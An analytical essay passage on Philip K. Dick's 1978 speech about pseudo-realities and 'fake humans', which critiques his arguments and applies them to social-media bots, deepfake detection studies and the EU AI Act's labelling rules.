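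He also changed his mind about the media. In Vancouver he said that writers like him had wrongly expected propaganda to make everyone alike. He thought television and newspapers had tried too hard to persuade, and the young had stopped listening. At the time he was more afraid of surveillance equipment, tranquillisers and the police. By 1978 he thought television might be able to control its viewers completely, but he didn't explain why they had become easier to influence.

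Dick's 1975 definition of the human consisted entirely of empathy, which his 1978 definition leaves out. The 1978 essay still shows empathy elsewhere. Dick gives all the money in his wallet to a stranded motorist, and he asks his audience to forgive Richard Nixon, whose circle he had called "base creatures" three years before. But his account of the authentic human doesn't require that person to care about anybody. A father who refuses to denounce a colleague, knowing that the police will punish his son for it, may be doing right, but he would fit Dick's definition just as well if he didn't care about his son.

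### The elastic person and the fanatic

Dick describes the authentic human as a "viable, elastic organism" that can bounce back and absorb the new. He says old customs and habits must perish so that this person can live. This differs from his much later emphasis on refusal, since someone who adapts to whatever comes along seems unlikely to stand up to a tyrant.

The two descriptions can fit one person. Suppose a nurse refuses to falsify a patient's record, loses her job and retrains as a teacher. She has adapted to a new profession, a lower income and different colleagues, and has refused only to lie. Dick presumably wants people to be flexible about how they live while still refusing to do a few things they must not do.

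But then they need to know which of their convictions are mere customs, and they can't tell by instinct. A town registrar in the 1960s who refused to marry a black man to a white woman could meet every condition in Dick's definition. He could feel at once that the marriage would be wrong, balk, calmly accept his dismissal and be forgotten, and he could be as certain as the nurse was. We can exclude him by stressing the word "knows", since nobody can know something that is false, but that requires a moral judgement that we have to make without the definition.

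The 1975 essay deals better with the registrar because it offers a test of empathy, which Dick left out of the later essay. The nurse refuses for the sake of a patient, while the registrar is indifferent to the couple in front of him. A test of empathy would not catch every fanatic, because many of them feel deeply for their own side, but it would at least draw attention to the people a refusal hurts.

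### Corrupted very quickly, or never

Dick's account is most inconsistent about what pseudo-realities do to people. In one place he says they produce fake humans, by which he means living people, "very quickly". Near the end he says they "never penetrate to the heart of true human beings". If everyone starts out as a true human being, one of these statements is false.

Perhaps not everyone starts out authentic. Dick says that authentic people "cannot be compelled to be what they are not", which sounds as if they were born that way, and in 1975 he had written that our affinities and aversions are "predetermined for us". On this view, television corrupts only people who were never authentic. That removes the contradiction, but it also removes most of the accusation, because the manufacturers of pseudo-realities would only be supplying opinions to people who had no genuine self to lose. It also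 leaves nothing for anyone to do, since a warning could not make a fake person real and a real person would not need one. This view is also hard to reconcile with another passage from 1975, in which Dick expects a man's dreams to turn him "from a mere machine into an authentic human".

Or perhaps people become authentic by refusing, much as the sufferers in the Vancouver speech become human during their ordeal. This idea is more attractive, and it gives people a reason to try, but it makes the claim of immunity empty. If a "true human being" is just someone the pseudo-realities have failed to reach, the claim is true by definition and would hold even if they reached everyone.

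The passage is best read as separating what people believe and buy from what they will do when it matters. Dick concedes that cereal companies can sell children enormous quantities of junk, but says that "the deep heart beats firmly" all the same. That would describe the *Baretta* viewer who won't inform on the family down the street. This reading is believable, and it needs neither a born elite nor a circular definition. But it means Dick must withdraw the phrase "fake humans" or admit that he meant only humans with some false opinions.

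Dick may have changed his mind as he wrote. He says that when he watches children watching television he is at first afraid, "and then I realise, They can't be corrupted or destroyed." The teenagers of 1972 were safe because they paid no attention, but these children watch, listen, understand and reject. He claims a child of the day can detect a lie faster than the wisest adult of twenty years earlier, and says he asks his own children when he wants to know what is true.

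Nobody can test Dick's comparison between the children of 1978 and the adults of 1958, and his evidence for it is slight. His four-year-old son, Christopher, was playing with a lantern when he looked up and said, "I am a fisherman. I fish for fish." Dick then noticed that the lantern was shaped like a fish, and took the remark as a sign that something holy was at work in the boy. But the lantern could have prompted the remark, as could Christopher's parents, who had just begun discussing Jesus in front of him. In any case, the boy hadn't detected a lie when he said it.

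The claim also conflicts with Dick's worry about "miscuing", since a child who can't follow a story can't see through it either. As for advertising, an American Psychological Association task force concluded in 2004 that children under about seven or eight generally don't recognise that a commercial is trying to persuade them. Older children may well do better, but the hucksters Dick mentioned were selling breakfast cereal, and many of their customers were Christopher's age.

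### Calling people androids

Some of the people Dick calls androids were ill. In his Vancouver speech he quoted someone with a schizoid personality, which he understood as a lack of feeling. This person had told him, "I receive signals from others", and said they could generate none without an injection. Dick commented that in this case "the soul is dead or never lived". He said that tranquillisers prescribed in psychiatric hospitals did "soul" damage because they made patients calm and predictable. He doesn't seem to have considered that a patient might want to be calm. He also thought that a person who had become an android would probably never be human again.

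Talking this way about people without empathy shows very little empathy. Dick might also have to include himself among them, since Sutin notes that Dick had placed his own personality near the schizoid end of the scale in his 1965 essay on schizophrenia. By 1978 he had stopped calling people androids, but "spurious humans" and "forgeries of themselves" are hardly kinder. A clerk might stamp a deportation order because she is afraid of losing her job. It makes sense to blame her for it, and to hope that she will refuse the next one, only if she is a human being and not a fake.

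Dick would reply that he is describing behaviour, which can change. This is the better side of his theory, and to express it he would only need to say that the clerk acted like a machine on one particular day.

In a chapter on Dick's mid-1960s novels in *How We Became Posthuman* (1999), the literary critic N. Katherine Hayles argues that his fiction undermines the distinction he tries to draw between humans and androids in his essays. She lists the traits he reserves for humans: setting their own goals, being unique and unpredictable, having emotions, and feeling alive. She points out that many of his human characters feel dead inside, while his androids rebel, grieve and make their own plans. The unfeeling android in his work, she adds, is typically a bright, cold woman. She links this figure to his mother and his twin sister Jane, who died at six weeks old, though this link depends on guesses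 about what Dick felt.

Her best observation, which involves no guesswork, is that by his own standard Dick was acting most like a machine when he went looking for the authentic human. He pursued one slim, dark-haired young woman after another, came to see such women as his allies against the android, and called the attraction a "tropism", his own word for the behaviour of machines.

Hayles believes that Dick's ideas about humans and androids were too tangled to work out in essays, and that he needed novels to do it. *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?*, published four years before the Vancouver speech, supports her view. In the novel, the authorities hold that androids lack empathy and therefore don't count as living beings, so bounty hunters may kill them. The android Rachael Rosen sleeps with the hunters because she has found that they can't bring themselves to kill androids afterwards,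 which suggests that she cares what happens to other androids. The only exception has been Phil Resch, a human who kills androids without feeling anything for them.

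## The essay in discussion of bots, deepfakes and generative AI

The authorities in that novel identify androids with an unreliable empathy test. In *Philip K. Dick and the Fake Humans* (Boston Review, January 2018), the political scientist Henry Farrell saw a similar failure on Twitter, where people were about as likely to pass on a message from a bot as one from a human. He quoted "How to Build a Universe" at length and argued that we live in Dick's future, "not George Orwell's or Aldous Huxley's". Other writers have since applied Dick's speech to deepfakes and language models, and have changed his argument in doing so.

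### From fembots to chatbots

Farrell thinks that today's systems of control, unlike those Orwell and Huxley imagined, mostly don't work. Companies collect enormous amounts of data about people, but their algorithms make mistakes in classifying it, and they find it increasingly hard to separate people's ordinary behaviour from the effects of manipulation, including manipulation by the companies themselves. This confusion helps deceptive programs succeed. A hack of Ashley Madison, a dating site for people who want to cheat on their spouses, revealed that tens of thousands of the women on it were "fembots", programs that had sent male customers millions of chatty messages. On Amazon, two competing bots raised the price of a biology book to $23,698,655.93.

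He also cited estimates that 9 to 15% of Twitter accounts were fake and that bots had produced about 20% of the measurable political discussion around the 2016 presidential election. These figures are dated, since the site has changed its name and owner and the bots of that time could barely hold a conversation. Even then, they were weak evidence of influence, because bots could write a fifth of the messages without accounting for a fifth of what people read, let alone believed. Farrell (2018), in *Futures of the Past*, a blog post about the essay, called Dick a poor futurist but a prophet who was "terrifyingly on target". One reader commented that bots had little effect on his life of work, kids and expensive health insurance.

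Farrell reposted the essay in his newsletter, Programmable Mutter, in November 2024 as *The PKD Dystopia*. In the preface, he says that an update would have a lot more about language models, but that the argument perhaps holds even better than before. He returned to Dick with the technology analyst Dan Wang in the Financial Times of 8 August 2026. In *Does Silicon Valley Dream of Philip K. Dick?*, Farrell and Wang (2026) argue that the technology industry presents itself in the terms of 1950s optimistic science fiction while building something closer to Dick's world of deranged billionaires and hallucinated realities. They draw mainly on his novels. According to the Italian translation, *Sfuggire alla Silicon valley con Philip K. Dick*, they also connect the speech's two questions with people who take text-predicting algorithms for friends, boyfriends or girlfriends, and add that these people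 perhaps prefer to believe it.

At the end, Farrell and Wang use Dick's definition of reality to advise readers to hold on to what doesn't go away when they stop believing in it. They suggest that much of what obsesses us, such as the hypnotic power of Donald Trump and Elon Musk, would fade if people refused to be entranced. Whether this works depends on how many people do it. SpaceX's share price would probably fall if investors in general stopped believing in cities on Mars, but Trump can still close a civil servant's office if she alone stops believing in him.

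The publicity for the 2024 isolarii edition presented Dick as a prophet too. FAD Magazine's notice of the book imagines him saying "I told you so" about AI, social media and propaganda, though it adds that he offered visions of the future rather than detailed plans. Krakauer had a different purpose in his introduction. He told the Santa Fe Institute that Dick raises questions about order, intelligence and control that complexity science can now start to address, and that he wanted to present some of the responses in "a lyrical and experimental style".

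Transmissions from Tomorrow's *Philip K. Dick's Most Disturbing Writing Isn't His Novels* applies the speech to language models most directly. The newsletter describes them as generators of pseudo-reality that let anyone do on demand what once took an institution, and it supposes that Dick would have felt "grimly vindicated". But Dick's distinctive claim was that pseudo-realities turn their audience into fake people, and a better machine for making pseudo-realities doesn't by itself show that they have this effect.

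### Programs in place of people

Dick's fake humans are living people whose outlook comes from pseudo-realities, while Farrell's are mostly programs. Farrell quotes Dick on people who become forgeries of themselves, and soon afterwards describes algorithms that appear human as "fake people generated by fake realities". But somebody programmed the fembots to keep male customers interested, so they were not the product of a false picture of the world. They fit the other half of Dick's loop better, in which fake humans generate fake realities. Together they gave each customer the impression that the site was full of willing women, though this deception did not make the customers any less human.

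The new meaning is easier to apply, because someone with access to the server can check whether a program runs an account, while nobody can say how many false opinions make a person fake. It also avoids insulting people. But it leaves out Dick's main worry, which was what pseudo-realities do to the people who absorb them. Farrell and Wang come closer to that worry with their chatbot partners, although a man with a chatbot girlfriend may know perfectly well that she is software, just as visitors to Disneyland know about the motors. Dick might have judged the chatbot less harshly than they do, since in 1975 he was ready to call a helpful machine human.

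Farrell's contrast between Dick and Orwell fits the novels better than the speech, in which Dick cites *1984* with approval and warns that television could control its viewers completely. Dick feared that a few broadcasters would give everyone the same picture. Farrell writes that the internet has broken this consensus into many realities, each with its own partly shared assumptions and facts. He mentions the gunman who stormed into Comet Ping Pong, a pizzeria in Washington, because conspiracy sites had convinced him that it was the centre of a child-trafficking ring.

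This change removes one objection to Dick's theory, because the makers of pseudo-realities no longer have to agree with one another. Each needs to convince only its own audience. But the change also makes total control much less likely, because people can leave one pseudo-reality for another. They can also still discover the facts, as the gunman did when he searched the pizzeria, found no captive children and gave himself up to the police.

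Most writers who borrow from the essay drop Dick's theology or treat it as background, but *The World Dick Made*, in the magazine Dispatches, presents the essay as a conspiracy theory in which Watergate proves that a higher power has begun to overthrow a cabal of politicians and businessmen. It compares this with QAnon, whose followers believe that a divinely chosen political right is secretly at war with progressive paedophiles. It also applies Dick's criticism of television viewers to Dick himself, concluding that he "fed himself his own reality".

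The comparison is fair to the style of thinking, because Dick also took coincidences for messages. The magazine's claim that he influenced QAnon is weaker, since it relies on resemblances between his plots and the books of the conspiracy writer David Icke. But his visions count against his own theory. His vision of ancient Rome came from his own mind, with some help from a necklace and perhaps an anaesthetic, and not from a network or corporation, so honest television would not have prevented it.

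Dick's confidence that children see through lies has fared no better. In Scientific American's *A deepfake can ruin you before breakfast*, Hany Farid, a digital forensics researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, calls social media for children a failed experiment and praises Australia for banning it for those under 16.

### Can people tell?

Farrell's claim that technology makes it hard to distinguish people from artificial things has more support now than it had in 2018. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) asked 165 people to distinguish photographs from pictures made with the image generator Midjourney. They were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and improved little with repeated attempts. Pavão deliberately chose difficult pictures, so people would probably do better with an ordinary selection.

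AI-generated voices may be harder to identify. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), people listened to 16 recordings of scam calls, some human and some AI, and classified an average of six correctly, fewer than the eight expected from random guessing. They listened for emotion and for qualities such as tone and hesitation, which generators increasingly reproduce. Education about phishing, in which criminals trick people into handing over passwords or money, made little difference. Listeners who had received it still got an average of 9.6 wrong.

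How well people recognise AI-generated video depends on how the software made it. *Synthetic Realities* (2026) describes an experiment in which 87 people watched 18 real and 18 AI-generated clips. They recognised 79% of the clips in which software had animated a still image, 49% of those in which it had extended the picture beyond its original frame, and 43% of those it had generated from a written description. They correctly identified 64% of the real clips. Overall, they were right about 60% of the time. The generators included Google's Veo 3, from 2025, and newer ones would probably fool people more often.

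These experiments don't reproduce ordinary life very well. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026), about a Reddit forum where people examine suspicious pictures and videos together, points out that earlier research typically gave individuals a fixed set of examples and an explicit task. Outside a laboratory, people can look up who posted a video or ask a friend, but no researcher has just told them that half the clips are artificial. Training can help with some material. People who learned about the flaws in AI-generated faces, or saw how software makes such faces, became more accurate.

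Even experts have trouble detecting deepfakes. In July 2026, Farid said in Here & Now's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026) that they were evading tools he had created to spot them. He is more hopeful about live video calls, because an impostor has to generate the fake in real time and software can examine hundreds of frames in a few seconds. In CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* (2026), he estimated that half of widely viewed internet content is fake. This estimate warrants more caution, because it depends heavily on whether the count includes content that misleads nobody about anything important, such as an AI-generated kitten, and because his company, GetReal, sells detection tools.

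### Belief and disbelief

The experiments tested whether people could recognise synthetic media, not whether it changed their beliefs. Farid says AI is supercharging fraud, for example through calls in which a grandmother hears a familiar voice. But such a call only has to deceive one person for a few minutes, while Dick's theory requires fakes to cause a lasting change in how people see the world. Even years of heavy television viewing are associated with only slightly different beliefs. Someone who mistakes a generated video of a politician for a real one may also have disliked him already.

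The opposite danger is that people disbelieve true things. Farrell suggested in 2018 that the worst effect of manipulation on social media might be distrust, as rumours spread by bots merge with rumours about bots. Dick's live bird among the machines at Disneyland, his "fake fake", illustrates this danger better than the passages his admirers usually quote. Viewers in *Synthetic Realities* took 36% of real footage for AI. The paper reports a consistent bias towards assuming that clips are synthetic. This is an overstatement, because its averages imply that viewers answered "AI" slightly less than half the time. But people who mistake a third of real footage for AI will be easy to persuade that an inconvenient recording is fake.

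Farid meets this problem in court, where lawyers bring him a recording or security video and ask how anyone can trust it. Detection software can make the problem worse if it often flags real material, and he told Scientific American that people would soon ignore such software, as they ignore car alarms. It is too early to say that doubt does more damage than deception, because it is much harder to measure how often people already reject true evidence as AI-generated than how often they misjudge a clip in an experiment.

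### Distrust before AI

In *The actual epistemic crisis*, the novelist and technology critic Doctorow (2026) agrees that AI makes it harder to know what is true, but thinks it harms a society that was already sick. Nobody can personally check the steel in a roof, the software in a car's brakes and the safety of a vaccine, which he estimates would take 200 PhDs. We rely on public agencies to weigh the evidence, and he argues that large corporations have captured many of them. He blames American drug regulators for failing to hold the makers of the opioid OxyContin responsible for a disaster.

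Doctorow argues that AI scams work partly because real institutions behave like scammers. A customer gives personal details to a caller claiming to be from her bank because her real bank also calls and demands them. A deepfake of a film star selling cryptocurrency is believable because film stars have sold it. He also shows that mass doubt doesn't require AI. Vladislav Surkov, Vladimir Putin's media strategist, announced that he was secretly funding some of the groups that opposed Putin, without saying which, and this cast suspicion on all of them.

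Doctorow's theory explains why a false message can sound plausible, but not why a cloned voice sounds real. When someone cloned Farid's voice and telephoned an attorney about a sensitive case, the attorney was responding to a colleague's voice and number, not to a corrupt bank or agency. He grew suspicious and rang Farid back, and they agreed on a code word. Better regulators would not have prevented the call, though they might make voice-cloning tools harder to get. Doctorow also doesn't compare countries that have trustworthy agencies with countries that don't, which would be the obvious way to test his theory.

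Still, he identifies a gap in Dick's argument. Dick's only defence against the manufacturers of pseudo-realities is an individual with sound instincts. Such a person may refuse to inform on a neighbour, but he can't tell by instinct whether his brakes are safe. For that he needs an institution he has reason to trust. Replying to Farrell and Wang in *You Are Here*, the political scientist Saunders (2026) also puts institutions at the centre. He rejects the debate over which writer predicted the present, arguing that every dystopia has partly come true because several kinds of institutional failure happened at once.

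### Labels for machines

Institutions can require labels. Dick objected that authors often can't say which parts of their work are true. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, mostly requires something easier. Companies must design AI systems that interact with people to make clear that they are machines, unless this is obvious. Makers of generators must mark synthetic text, images, sound and video in a form that software can detect. Anyone who uses AI professionally to create a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed giving makers of generators already on the market until February 2027 to add the marks.

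Someone who generates a video of a flooded town may not know whether the town has flooded, but he knows that a machine made the video from his description. He can therefore honestly attach a provenance label, which records how the video was made. The rule about interacting with people would also cover a dating site that used a language model as Ashley Madison used its fembots. The Act treats fiction much as Dick did. Evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works need only a discreet disclosure that doesn't spoil the work.

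Under its rules for journalism, a publisher must disclose that AI generated a text on a matter of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The exception gives readers someone to hold to account, but it also means they can't infer from a missing label that a human wrote the article. They also can't tell from a label whether the journalist named in the byline exists.

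People who mean to deceive will leave the label off. If all honest publishers use labels, an unlabeled deepfake may look more authentic. Farid expects little from chasing individual fakes, since someone can generate a hundred more in thirty seconds. He would rather make companies liable for harmful products and pressure the hosts, app stores and payment firms that help people profit from them.

Knowing a video's provenance also leaves many disputes unsettled. In February 2026 a Tomahawk missile hit an elementary school in Iran and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. According to CBS News, President Trump initially suggested the missile could have belonged to Iran or another country, and Iran released a video as evidence that the missile was American. A reliable label could show that a camera had recorded the video, but not who had fired the missile.
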